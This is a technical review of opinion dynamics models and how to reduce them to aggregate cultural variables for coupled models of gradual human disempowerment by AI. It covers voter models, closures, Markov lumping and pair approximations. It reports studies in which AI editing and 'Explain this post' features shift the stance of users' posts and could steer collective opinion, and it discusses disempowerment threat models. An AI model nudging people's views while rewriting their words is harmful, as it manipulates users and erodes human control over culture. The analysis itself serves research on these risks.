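# Reducing opinion models to cultural variables for coupled models of human disempowerment

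## Opinion models, aggregate variables and coupled models of disempowerment

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another. Researchers mostly use agent-based models, which simulate each individual and the rules by which individuals affect one another. Models of whole societies are far coarser. An economist may describe a country by its output and labour's share of income, and a political scientist may add an index of democracy. To add culture to a model with those variables, a modeller has to reduce the simulated people's opinions to one or two numbers.

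The problem comes up in research on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. Because these three domains affect one another, a formal model of disempowerment needs to include them all.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that economies, cultures and states today broadly deliver what people want. They call this property alignment and trace it to two causes. The explicit cause is that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The implicit cause, which they suspect matters more, is that these systems run on human labour and thought, so a system that harms its people badly enough also harms itself. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them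 educated and productive. An ideology that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear along with them.

AI weakens the implicit cause first. If AI does most of the work, households lose their wage income and matter less as consumers. The state can tax AI profits instead of citizens and so depend less on its population, as governments with large oil revenues already do. AI systems can also write, spread and select cultural material, so ideas can survive without people to hold them or pass them on. The explicit controls then weaken too, because strikes and boycotts only work for people whose labour and spending matter. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, because firms, officials and private individuals each adopt AI when it is cheaper or better at a particular task.

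The losses then spread between the three systems, each of which influences the other two, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Companies lobby governments and own media platforms. Governments regulate markets and set school curricula. Public opinion affects votes, and a stigma against an industry can cut off its supply of talent. These links, usually seen as checks and balances, carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. Relieving a loss in one system can also shift the burden to another. If the state supports citizens who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. The later paper *Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture an even larger part, as the entry point of the whole spiral. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cascade in which human agency decays in all three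 domains at once.

*Gradual Disempowerment* contains no equations, so any system of differential equations attributed to it was added by someone else. Its only quantitative figure is an illustrative curve, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. The curve has no cultural or political variable. The paper does ask where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and locating them would probably require a formal model.

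### Four opinion models

In the voter model, the simplest place to start, each person holds one of two opinions, 0 or 1. At each step, a randomly chosen person copies the opinion of one of their neighbours in the social network, also chosen at random. Any finite connected population eventually reaches unanimity, after which nobody can change opinion. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in their review *Opinion dynamics* that when everyone can meet everyone, the average time to unanimity grows in proportion to the size of the population.

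In the noisy voter model, each person copies others but also switches opinion spontaneously at some rate $a$, so unanimity is never permanent. Starnini and colleagues show a simulation of 500 people who all interact with one another. At a low rate of spontaneous change (1/2000), the population stays close to unanimity and occasionally flips to the other opinion. At a high rate (1/50), it hovers around an even split. The transition between these two regimes exists only in finite populations, so a reduction that assumes infinitely many people will miss it.

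In bounded confidence models an opinion is a number, usually between 0 and 1, and people listen only to those who already think roughly as they do. In the Hegselmann–Krause version everyone moves at once to the average of all opinions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their own:

$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in I_i(t)}x_j(t),\qquad I_i(t)=\{\,j:\ |x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of person $i$ at time $t$, and $I_i(t)$ is the set of people whom $i$ takes seriously, including $i$. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch version, two people meet at random and, if their opinions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, each moves some fraction of the way towards the other. A wide confidence bound leads to consensus, while a narrow one leaves separate clusters whose members no longer influence anyone outside. For a very large population whose opinions start out evenly spread,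 the Deffuant–Weisbuch model is guaranteed to reach full consensus once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/2. Each meeting in that model leaves the pair's average opinion unchanged, so a cultural variable defined as the population's average opinion would stay constant whether the population reached consensus or split into separate clusters.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model has no such cut-off. People average over everyone who influences them, but their initial opinion keeps pulling them back:

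$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is the influence of person $j$ on person $i$, and each person's incoming weights add up to one. The number $\lambda_i$ measures person $i$'s stubbornness, though some researchers, including Starnini and colleagues, use $\lambda$ for the opposite quantity, openness to influence. The anchor can let disagreement persist forever, even in a well-connected population.

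### Adding a dominant source

None of these rules includes a dominant source, meaning one broadcaster, platform or AI system that directly influences most of the population. Such a source is easy to add to the voter model. *Voting Contagion* (2016) adds network nodes that others can copy but that never copy anyone, to represent mass media and other outside influences on voters. *Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics* (2007) uses a single number, $B$, for the probability that a person interacts with the media message rather than with another person.

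Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, extend the Friedkin–Johnsen model to an AI system that rewrites or explains what people post. Their AI has a position $\nu$ that it treats as neutral. When somebody with opinion $x$ posts, others perceive $mx+(1-m)\nu$, where $m$ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller $m$ means a stronger pull. Put into the update rule, this gives

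$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\Big[m\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-m)\,\nu\Big].$$

The authors call the AI an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion, attached to every person in the network.

Small distortions add up in this model. Suppose everyone is equally stubborn, with $\lambda=0.2$, and has the same total influence on others, and the AI shifts each post a tenth of the way towards its own position $\nu$, so $m=0.9$. After one round, the average opinion has moved 8% of the way from its starting point to $\nu$. People then repeat the shifted opinions to one another and the AI shifts them again, so the average eventually settles about 29% of the way there. With an AI at 0.8, an average that starts at 0.4, which is mild opposition, rises to 0.51.

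There is some evidence for this pull. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, significantly shifted the stance of the posts it improved on every topic tested, towards support on all but atheism. The biases were largely similar across model families, which makes it more reasonable to treat several competing AI systems as one source. However, the experiment measured changes to text. The claim that readers' opinions follow, by the amounts in the equation, comes from the opinion model.

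### Aggregates and closures

An aggregate, or cultural state variable, is a number that is computed from all individual opinions and represents culture in a larger model, such as the share of people who hold opinion 1. It is easy to compute an aggregate from a simulation, but hard to predict its next value from its present value alone, without the individual opinions.

Majmudar, Krone and colleagues (2015) illustrate the difficulty in *Voter Models and External Influence*. They study a voter model in which outside events occasionally change many people's opinions at once, on networks where all $N$ people have the same number of contacts, $k$. Without these events, the number of people with opinion 1 rises only if the simulation picks someone with opinion 0 who then copies a neighbour with opinion 1. The probability of this is exactly $L/(Nk)$, where $L$ is the number of active links, meaning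 links between people with different opinions. $L$ depends on who knows whom, which the aggregate does not include.

Majmudar and colleagues eliminate $L$ with a mean-field approximation, which replaces each person's actual contacts with the population average. If a share $c$ of the population holds opinion 1, the probability becomes $c(1-c)$, which contains no terms for individuals. Such an approximation is a closure, an assumption that expresses unknown quantities in terms of the aggregates already tracked, so that the equations are self-contained.

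Whether the assumption is harmless depends on the network. Take 1,000 people with four contacts each, split evenly between the two opinions. The closed formula gives a probability of 1/4. If the two halves form separate camps with only 20 links between them, the true probability is 20/4000, or 0.005, so the closed equation would make opinions change fifty times too fast. With outside events included again, Majmudar and colleagues found that solutions of their closed equation closely matched simulations on a network of 500 people and on a 25-by-25 grid. They left networks where people have different numbers of contacts to later work.

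### The general coupled form

With culture reduced to a number $c$, it can take its place beside an economic variable $E$, say the share of income that goes to people, and a political variable $P$, say how closely policy follows citizens' wishes:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=f(c,E,P),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=g(c,E,P),\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=h(c,E,P).$$

Each equation is a module, the part of the model that describes one domain. The system allows six cross-influences, the same six that Kulveit and colleagues describe in words. Culture affects the economy and the state only through $c$, so any aspect of culture that $c$ leaves out cannot affect them.

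A small example shows how an opinion model can supply $f$. Take the noisy voter model with all-to-all contact, add a source that always broadcasts opinion 1, and let $c$ be the share of people who agree with it. When people update, they copy the source with probability $B$ and otherwise copy one another. Copying among people cancels out on average, which leaves

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=B\,(1-c)+a\,(1-2c).$$

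For fixed $B$, agreement with the source settles at $(B+a)/(B+2a)$. If AI companies buy more reach as their share of the economy grows, $B$ becomes a function of $E$, which couples the cultural equation to the economic one.

Most society-level models posit their equations without this derivation. *Corruption as a self-sustained collective state in political systems* (2026), for instance, uses coarse-grained variables that summarize many individual interactions, but does not model the interactions themselves. Another approach is to fit equations to historical data, as *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) does for democracy, inequality and income per head in 148 countries and territories from 1992 to 2022. Fitting requires a historical record, and none exists for a society in which AI produces most of the culture. This is a good reason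 to try deriving $f$ from assumptions about individuals.

Modellers want so few equations partly for speed. A simulation of individuals needs many runs for each parameter setting, whereas a computer solves three equations almost instantly. A small model also has fewer parameters to guess, but this advantage shrinks quickly as variables are added. The five-equation model in *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) already has 17 interaction strengths, 17 delays and 5 growth rates to set.

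The main attraction is probably that small systems of equations allow stability analysis. Let $u$ and $v$ be small losses of human influence in culture and politics, measured from a steady state. Suppose each would heal by itself at rates $k_1$ and $k_2$, while each feeds the other with strengths $g_1$ and $g_2$:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-k_1u+g_1v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-k_2v+g_2u.$$

If all four numbers are positive, small losses die away as long as the product of the two healing rates, $k_1k_2$, exceeds the product of the two feedbacks, $g_1g_2$, and grow once $g_1g_2$ is larger. The crossover is the kind of tipping point Kulveit and colleagues ask about, and a modeller can find it with a line of algebra.

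The signs of the feedbacks matter as much as their sizes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedbacks that reinforce the risk and omit those that would damp it, such as people mobilising against AI. If a cultural loss provokes political resistance in the two equations above, so that $g_2$ is negative, the steady state is stable however strong the feedbacks are. Jedlička's objection is a little too strong as a reading of Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss checks and balances and argue that these can fail or backfire. But their argument is verbal and doesn't estimate how the damping compares with the reinforcement. A coupled model has to allow feedbacks of either sign.

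Two questions remain before anyone can write such a model down. The first is what the reduction loses. Some of culture is lost before any mathematics, because Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs, practices, values, art and media as culture, while Starnini and colleagues explicitly leave the dynamics of values, norms and practices out of their review of opinion models. Closures then lose more, as the example of the two camps showed.

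The other question is which $c$ to use. There are three main candidates (formal measures come later):

- Opinion diversity is how varied opinions are, for example the chance that two random people disagree.
- Polarization is the degree to which opinions form separated camps.
- Alignment with the source is how close opinions are to the position of the dominant source, which is a different thing from the alignment of AI systems or of institutions with human wishes.

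The channels that Kulveit and colleagues describe do not settle the choice, because votes and stigma depend on which side people are on, while polarizing narratives depend on how far apart people are. Their proposed cultural metrics do not help much either, since these mostly track AI's part in culture, such as the share of widely consumed content that humans create, rather than what people believe. Two populations can also match on some candidate variables and be opposites on another. A population that unanimously shares the AI's position and one that unanimously rejects it both have no diversity and no polarization, but only the second is likely to vote for limits on the AI.

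## When an aggregate follows its own equation exactly

The closed equation of Majmudar and colleagues was an approximation, and it failed badly when the population was split into two camps. Some aggregates need no approximation, because their current value determines the probabilities of their next value, whatever the individual opinions are. Aggregates with this property are rare, and small changes to a model can remove it.

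### Lumping a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains* (Banisch, Lima and Araújo, 2011) points out that many opinion simulations are Markov chains, provided that the state is the full list of everyone's opinions. With two possible opinions and 100 people, there are $2^{100}$ such lists, or about $10^{30}$. A modeller who records only the number of people with opinion 1 groups together all lists with the same number, which leaves 101 groups.

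The lumped process is usually not a Markov chain. For it to be one, all lists in a group must have the same total probability of moving into any other given group. For any two groups $A$ and $B$,

$$\sum_{y\in B}P(x,y)=\sum_{y\in B}P(x',y)\qquad\text{for all }x,x'\in A,$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of going from list $x$ to list $y$ in one step. Ward, Timár and Simon (2025), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks*, give the same condition for continuous time, with rates instead of probabilities. Where it fails, they average the rates over each group, which produces an approximate closure.

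The voter model meets the condition on a complete graph, a network in which everyone can copy everyone else with equal probability. Suppose $k$ of $N$ people support opinion 1 and the rest oppose it. Each step draws one person to copy and one to be copied, so there are $N^2$ possible draws if people may also draw themselves. The number of supporters rises by one when an opponent copies a supporter, which happens in $k(N-k)$ draws, and falls by one when a supporter copies an opponent, which happens in equally many. Both probabilities are therefore $k(N-k)/N^2$, regardless of which $k$ people are supporters. With $c=k/N$ this is $c(1-c)$, the formula that Majmudar and colleagues used as an approximation.

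Here $c$ exactly follows a random process, which contains more information than an equation for its average. Since gains and losses are equally likely, the average of $c$ over many runs never changes, so its equation is $dc/dt=0$. Yet every population eventually becomes unanimous, which takes 6,880 steps on average for 100 people who start evenly split. The probability that opinion 1 wins equals its initial share. For a population that starts evenly split, the equation for the average alone would wrongly predict a permanent even split.

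### Networks that break the condition

Removing one link is enough to break the condition. In *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, Banisch and Lima (2012) take three people and cut the link between two of them, which leaves a line. Four copying events are now possible, one in each direction along each link. Suppose each has probability 1/4. If the only supporter of opinion 1 is in the middle, two of the four events turn that person into an opponent, so support vanishes with probability 1/2. If the supporter is at an end, only one event does so, and the probability is 1/4. The number of supporters therefore no longer determines the probability that support vanishes.

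The count's history then carries information that its present value lacks. When the supporter is in the middle, every copying event changes the number of supporters, so if the count has stayed at one for a step, the supporter must be at an end. Banisch, Lima and Araújo warn that a lumped process can acquire this kind of memory, and that it can be infinitely long.

Recording the middle person's opinion separately from the number of supporters at the two ends gives six groups instead of four, and these do form a Markov chain. Banisch and Lima prove that, in general, a modeller can lump together people who are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves all interaction probabilities unchanged. The total number of supporters forms a Markov chain only if everyone is interchangeable with everyone else.

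Their most useful case for social modelling has two communities of 50 people, with links between communities a hundred times weaker than links within them. Two numbers, the supporters of opinion 1 in each community, describe this population exactly and have 2,601 possible combinations. If 25 people in each community support opinion 1, reaching unanimity takes 9,437 steps on average. If everyone in one community supports it and everyone in the other rejects it, the average is 11,921 steps. Total support is 50% in both cases, so a coupled model with total support as its single cultural variable could not distinguish them.

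The number of groups grows very quickly on less symmetrical networks. For $N$ people in a ring who each interact only with their two neighbours, Banisch and Lima's method leaves at least $2^N/N$ groups, which is about $10^{28}$ for 100 people. Real social networks have far fewer interchangeable people than a ring does, so exact lumping is mainly useful for stylised populations of a few uniform communities.

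### Conserved weighted averages

An aggregate can fail the lumping condition and still have an average that follows an exact equation. In the earlier example of two separate camps, the closed formula overestimated gains and losses equally, so it still correctly predicted that average support stays constant.

This cancellation requires everyone to have the same number of contacts. Suppose neighbours $i$ and $j$ disagree and have $k_i$ and $k_j$ contacts. The voter model picks $i$ with probability $1/N$, and $i$ then copies $j$ with probability $1/k_i$. So $i$ adopts $j$'s opinion with probability $1/(Nk_i)$, and $j$ adopts $i$'s with probability $1/(Nk_j)$. If $i$ has 40 contacts and $j$ has four, $j$ is ten times as likely to switch, so average support drifts towards the opinions of well-connected people.

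Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks*, show that weighting each opinion by the person's number of contacts removes the drift. The weighted average is

$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i k_i x_i}{\sum_i k_i}.$$

When $i$ copies $j$, the numerator changes by $k_i(x_j-x_i)$. This happens with probability $1/(Nk_i)$, so the expected change is $(x_j-x_i)/N$. The expected change from $j$ copying $i$ is $(x_i-x_j)/N$, so the two cancel on every link, and $\omega$ stays constant when averaged over many runs. In simulations with 1,000 people, Suchecki and colleagues gave one opinion to the better-connected half and the other opinion to the rest. The plain average started at an even split and moved quickly towards the opinion of the better-connected half.

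The plain average $c$ can change a lot even without an outside source. Suppose 10% of people have 40 contacts each and hold opinion 1, while the other 90% have four contacts each and hold opinion 0. Then $c$ is 0.10, but the contact-weighted average $\omega$ is $4/7.6$, or about 0.53. In a large random network where each person updates about once per unit of time, $c$ approximately follows $dc/dt=\omega-c$. Average support therefore rises from 10% to about 53% after each person has updated a few times.

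The right weights also depend on who starts an exchange. Moretti, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Heterogenous mean-field analysis of a generalized voter-like model on networks*, derive the conserved average for a family of copying rules and show that it equals the probability that the population eventually agrees on opinion 1. In the standard voter model, each person's weight is their number of contacts, and this probability is 53% in the example. If each exchange instead uses a randomly chosen link and a random direction of copying along it, everyone counts equally and the probability is 10%. If the person picked imposes their opinion on a random contact, the weight is one divided by the number of contacts, and the probability falls to about 1%. Opinion surveys do not record which of these rules people follow.

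People on social media often follow others who don't follow them back. For networks with such one-way links, *Conservation laws for voter-like models on directed networks* (Serrano, Klemm and colleagues, 2009) finds the weights by solving an eigenvector equation. Under the standard voter rule on a random network, a person's weight is proportional to the number of people who can copy them. The result requires that influence can travel from anyone to anyone else, which rules out a dominant source that copies nobody. With one such source in a finite connected network, only the source's own opinion is conserved, and everybody eventually adopts it.

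In a coupled model, the political equation would probably need $c$, because elections count each person once, while the cultural equation uses $\omega$. On an uneven network, a modeller may have to track both.

### The average under AI editing

The model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, in which an AI system shifts every expressed opinion $x$ to $mx+(1-m)\nu$, has no randomness. One can therefore ask directly whether the next average opinion follows from the present one. It does under two assumptions: everyone has the same stubbornness $\lambda$, and each person's total influence on others equals one, just as the total influence on each person does. (Mathematicians call such an influence matrix doubly stochastic.) Averaging the update rule over all people then removes the network entirely. With $c(t)$ for the average opinion,

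$$c(t+1)=\lambda c(0)+(1-\lambda)\big[m\,c(t)+(1-m)\nu\big].$$

Subtracting $c(t)$ from both sides separates the two forces at work:

$$c(t+1)-c(t)=\lambda\,[c(0)-c(t)]+(1-\lambda)(1-m)\,[\nu-c(t)].$$

Stubbornness pulls the average back to where it began, and the AI pulls it towards $\nu$. The average comes to rest where the two balance:

$$c^*=\frac{\lambda c(0)+(1-\lambda)(1-m)\nu}{1-(1-\lambda)m}.$$

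With the earlier values of $\lambda=0.2$ and $m=0.9$, an initial average of 0.4, and the AI now at $\nu=0.7$, a single edit moves the average expressed opinion by 0.03. The equilibrium is about 0.486, so the lasting shift is 0.086, nearly three times the effect of one edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the lasting shift exceeds the shift from a single edit whenever $m(1-\lambda)>\lambda$.

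A coupled model also needs to know how far the average moves if the source changes its position. Differentiating the equilibrium gives

$$\frac{\partial c^*}{\partial\nu}=\frac{(1-\lambda)(1-m)}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}.$$

This sensitivity is about 0.29 in the example, so moving the AI from 0.7 to 0.8 would raise average opinion by 0.029. It doesn't depend on where the population or the AI starts, but it depends heavily on stubbornness. With the same light editing, it is 0.09 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.66 at $\lambda=0.05$. Without stubbornness it is 1, and the population ends up exactly where the AI is, however light the edits.

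The exact equation covers only the average. Suppose half the population starts at 0.2 and half at 0.6. The final gap between the halves is 0.08 if everyone listens equally to everyone, but 0.29 if each half listens only to itself. The average ends at 0.486 in both cases. A modeller who wants diversity or polarization as the cultural variable therefore still needs the network, even when the average follows its own equation exactly.

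### Measured biases and network simulations

The values of $m$ and $\nu$ above are invented, but the editing experiments of Tsirtsis and colleagues give some idea of real ones. Five classifiers scored the original and edited texts on 13 contested topics, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

Some edits reversed the writer's position. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of posts against feminism into posts that scored as favourable, and under 1% of favourable posts into opposing ones. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 1%. The classifiers were right only about 82% of the time on this topic, so some of the reversals may be scoring errors, but the errors would have to be very lopsided to explain the whole difference. The main estimates of bias exclude reversals because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view.

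Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to find $\nu$. Across models and topics, the correlation between the opinion a model stated and the bias in its edits was only 0.41. On atheism, the models stated favourable opinions but tended to make posts less favourable when editing them.

Platforms can also move the source's position through the instructions they give the AI model. Tsirtsis and colleagues replicated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the AI model Grok adds context to a post, for 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Of the claims Grok added to pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. Of the claims it added to pro-life posts, most supported the post's stance and 4% opposed it. The bias was no longer statistically significant after they removed one guideline, which called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives".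 This audit covers one topic and posts from 2016, so it provides little evidence about Grok's position in general. But it suggests that a coupled model should treat $\nu$ as something a company can choose and perhaps a government can press the company to change.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether the amplification persists without the simplifying assumptions by simulating about 81,000 users on a real Twitter follower network. Stubbornness varied between people, only some used the AI, and the edits followed the curves measured for Gemma 3 12B instead of a straight line. When 60% of users adopted the AI, average opinion on abortion always shifted in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the average one-off effect. The shift was largest when initial opinions were almost balanced and the AI favoured the minority. In the exact formula, the ratio can't exceed $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$,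 so matching the largest result would require $\lambda$ of about 0.1 or less.

The average also settled in these simulations, even when some individuals kept changing their minds. This is encouraging for modeling culture as a single variable, but an average can settle without following an equation of its own.

### Unequal stubbornness

Stubbornness that differs between people breaks the exact equation. Keep the two halves that start at 0.2 and 0.6, and keep average stubbornness at 0.2, but let one half have 0.3 and the other 0.1. With $m=0.9$ and $\nu=0.7$ as before, the average opinion settles at these values:

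| Who is more stubborn | Everyone listens to everyone | Each half listens only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| The half at 0.2 | 0.414 | 0.471 |
| The half at 0.6 | 0.557 | 0.528 |

All six populations have the same initial average, the same average stubbornness and the same AI. The average ends above or below the midpoint of 0.5 depending on which half is more stubborn, and the network now affects the outcome too.

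Without an AI, differences in stubbornness can have even more extreme effects. In *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion*, Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied how to maximise or minimise total opinion by changing only people's resistance to persuasion. They proved that an optimum can always be reached by setting each person's resistance to its minimum or maximum. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search* (2020), total opinion is lowest when the person with the lowest initial opinion is fully resistant and everyone else is fully compliant, in which case the initial average does not affect the result.

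The update rule shows where the closure fails. When stubbornness varies, the social part of the next average is

$$\frac{m}{N}\sum_j x_j(t)\sum_i(1-\lambda_i)W_{ij}.$$

Person $j$'s opinion now counts according to how much the less stubborn people listen to $j$, so two populations with the same average opinion today can have different averages tomorrow.

As with the voter model, different weights can help. On a connected network there are positive weights $w_i$ and a number $\mu$ that satisfy

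$$\sum_i w_i(1-\lambda_i)W_{ij}=\mu w_j\qquad\text{for every }j,$$

and the average opinion with these weights again follows its own equation exactly. But finding them requires the full influence network and everyone's stubbornness, which is most of the information that the reduction was supposed to discard. The repair also needs stubbornness to stay fixed. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulate a variant in which people become less stubborn as the posts they see move away from their initial opinion. The update rule is then no longer linear, and in general no fixed set of weights gives an exact equation.

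## Mean-field and pair approximations for opinions on networks

Exact equations require either interchangeable people or weights that a modeller rarely knows. For other networks, physicists and mathematicians have developed a series of approximations, each keeping more information than the last about who disagrees with whom.

Gleeson (2012), in *Binary-state dynamics on complex networks*, puts two-opinion models into a common form that makes the steps easy to compare. A model consists of the rates at which a person with $k$ contacts, $m$ of whom support opinion 1, switches from opinion 0 to 1 and back. In the voter model these rates are $m/k$ and $(k-m)/k$. The number $m$ varies from person to person, and the approximations differ mainly in how they estimate it.

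### Mean-field approximations

Plain mean-field assumes that each of a person's contacts is a supporter with probability $c$, the share of supporters in the whole population, whatever the person's own opinion. A link is then active with probability $2c(1-c)$, the chance that two random people disagree. But linked people agree more often than random pairs do, because a link is inactive right after one end copies the other. The error is largest on sparse networks, since that one link is a quarter of a person's links if they have four contacts but a fortieth if they have 40.

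Heterogeneous mean-field keeps a separate share of supporters, $x_k$, for people with $k$ contacts. Moretti and colleagues name two assumptions behind it. People with the same number of contacts behave alike, and the fixed network gives way to one whose links constantly change at random, so that only the numbers of contacts matter. For the voter model on a random network this gives

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=\omega-x_k,$$

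where time counts updates per person and $\omega$ is the contact-weighted average that the voter model conserves. Within a few updates per person, every group has the same share of supporters, $\omega$. In a finite population $\omega$ then wanders slowly until it hits 0 or 1. Baronchelli, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Voter models on weighted networks*, use this separation into a fast and a slow stage to calculate the average time to consensus. When all links have equal weight, it is

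$$T=-N\,\frac{\langle k\rangle^2}{\langle k^2\rangle}\,\big[\omega\ln\omega+(1-\omega)\ln(1-\omega)\big],$$

where $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number of contacts and $\langle k^2\rangle$ the average of its square.

If everyone has the same number of contacts and the population starts evenly split, $T$ is $0.69N$. For 100 people, this is about 6,930 single steps, close to the exact 6,880 for a complete graph. Unequal numbers of contacts shorten the time. In the earlier example, where 10% of people have 40 contacts and the rest have four, $\langle k\rangle^2/\langle k^2\rangle$ is 0.33, so consensus from an even weighted split takes $0.23N$. The effect grows with population size on networks with a few extremely well-connected people. If the share of people with $k$ contacts falls as $k^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 2 and 3, the consensus time grows as $N^{(\gamma-1)/2}$. At $\gamma=2.5$,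 a population ten times as large takes 5.6 times as long. Above $\gamma=3$, the time is proportional to $N$.

The second assumption can fail badly. When people strongly favour well-connected contacts, heterogeneous mean-field sometimes predicts a consensus time that doesn't grow with the population, but Baronchelli and colleagues found that it did grow in simulations on fixed networks. When people copied almost exclusively those with about as many contacts as themselves, Moretti and colleagues found that consensus took longer than predicted and that the times varied widely.

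### Deriving the pair approximation

The pair approximation adds the density of active links, $\rho$, which is the fraction of all links that are active. It assumes that, given a person's own opinion, the opinions of their contacts are independent of one another. Vazquez and Eguíluz (2008), in *Analytical Solution of the Voter Model on Disordered Networks*, derived it for the voter model on random networks as follows.

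A population of $N$ people has $N\langle k\rangle/2$ links, of which $\rho N\langle k\rangle/2$ are active. Every active link has exactly one end at a supporter. If supporters are about as well connected as everyone else, they have $cN\langle k\rangle$ link ends in total. Dividing the first number of ends by the second gives the probability that a random contact of a supporter is an opponent, and the same reasoning works for opponents:

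$$\theta_1=\frac{\rho}{2c},\qquad \theta_0=\frac{\rho}{2(1-c)}.$$

The share of supporters falls when a supporter copies an opponent, at rate $c\,\theta_1$, and rises when an opponent copies a supporter, at rate $(1-c)\,\theta_0$. Both rates equal $\rho/2$, so $dc/dt=0$.

To find the change in $\rho$, take someone with $k$ contacts who disagrees with $n$ of them. This person switches with probability $n/k$. The $n$ active links then become inactive and the other $k-n$ become active, so the number of active links changes by $k-2n$. Because of the independence assumption, $n$ follows a binomial distribution with $k$ trials and probability $\theta$, whose mean is $k\theta$ and whose mean square is $k\theta+k(k-1)\theta^2$. The expected change in active links per update is therefore

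$$\Big\langle \frac{n}{k}(k-2n)\Big\rangle=\theta\,\big[(k-2)-2(k-1)\theta\big].$$

Averaging this over all people, with $\theta_1$ for supporters and $\theta_0$ for opponents, and dividing by the number of links gives the second equation:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\frac{2\rho}{\langle k\rangle}\left[(\langle k\rangle-2)-(\langle k\rangle-1)\,\frac{\rho}{2c(1-c)}\right].$$

When few links are active, a typical person who switches agrees with most of their contacts, so switching creates more disagreement than it removes. When many links are active, it removes more. For more than two contacts on average, the two effects balance at

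$$\rho^*=2c(1-c)\,\frac{\langle k\rangle-2}{\langle k\rangle-1}.$$

At equal shares this is $(\langle k\rangle-2)/(2(\langle k\rangle-1))$, or 0.33 for an average of four contacts and 0.44 for ten. The mean-field approximation gives 0.5 in both cases.

Vazquez and Eguíluz tested the relation between $\rho$ and $c$ on networks of 10,000 people with averages of 3 to 30 contacts. In each run, the ratio of $\rho$ to $c(1-c)$ fluctuated around the predicted constant, and the fluctuations were larger on sparser networks and near consensus. One run with an average of four contacts began with random opinions, so half the links were active. In that run, $\rho$ dropped to about a third almost immediately, then followed the predicted curve as $c$ wandered until everyone agreed.

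They also report a lower plateau, $(\langle k\rangle-2)/(3(\langle k\rangle-1))$, which is 0.22 for four contacts. This is the average over all runs that have not yet reached consensus, many of which have moved far from an even split.

Opinions change at a rate proportional to $\rho$, so the mean-field approximation overestimates this rate by 50% when each person has four contacts and by 12.5% when each has ten. For 1,000 people with four contacts each, correcting for this raises the consensus time from 693 to 1,040 updates per person.

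In the earlier example of two camps, only 1% of links are active, because just 20 connect the camps. Starting the pair approximation from $\rho=0.01$ gives the correct initial rate of opinion change, which mean-field overestimated by a factor of fifty. But the density of active links then rises too quickly, because the equations represent only this density and not the camps. In the approximation, it reaches half its plateau after about 3.5 updates per person. If contacts within each camp are random, the two-camp population needs about 17, because each camp's opinion can enter the other only through those 20 links.

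### Active links as a measure of order

Average support over many runs of a voter model can stay at 50% while every population becomes unanimous, as on the complete graph, so it is useless for tracking progress towards consensus. The average density of active links, by contrast, falls to zero. According to the pair approximation, it does so exponentially once the plateau has formed:

$$\langle\rho(t)\rangle=\rho^*_0\,e^{-2t/\tau},\qquad \tau=N\,\frac{\langle k\rangle-1}{\langle k\rangle-2}\,\frac{\langle k\rangle^2}{\langle k^2\rangle},$$

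where $\rho^*_0$ is the plateau for the initial shares. With 1,000 people and four contacts each, the average density halves every 520 updates per person. Vazquez and Eguíluz compared the formula with averages over 1,000 runs on four types of random network, with an average of eight contacts and up to 10,000 people, and found good agreement.

As a cultural variable, $\rho$ measures how often people disagree with those they talk to, while $2c(1-c)$ measures how often two random members of the population disagree. But $\rho$ can't replace $c$, because it is zero once everyone agrees, whichever opinion they share.

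The derivation extends easily to the earlier model with a dominant source, which people copy with probability $B$ while also switching spontaneously at rate $a$. Neither the source nor spontaneous switching depends on a person's contacts, so these switches change the number of active links by $k-2n$ regardless of $n$. The equation for $c$ stays the same, and the one for $\rho$ becomes

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=(1-B)\,\frac{2\rho}{\langle k\rangle}\left[(\langle k\rangle-2)-(\langle k\rangle-1)\frac{\rho}{2c(1-c)}\right]+2B(1-c-\rho)+2a(1-2\rho).$$

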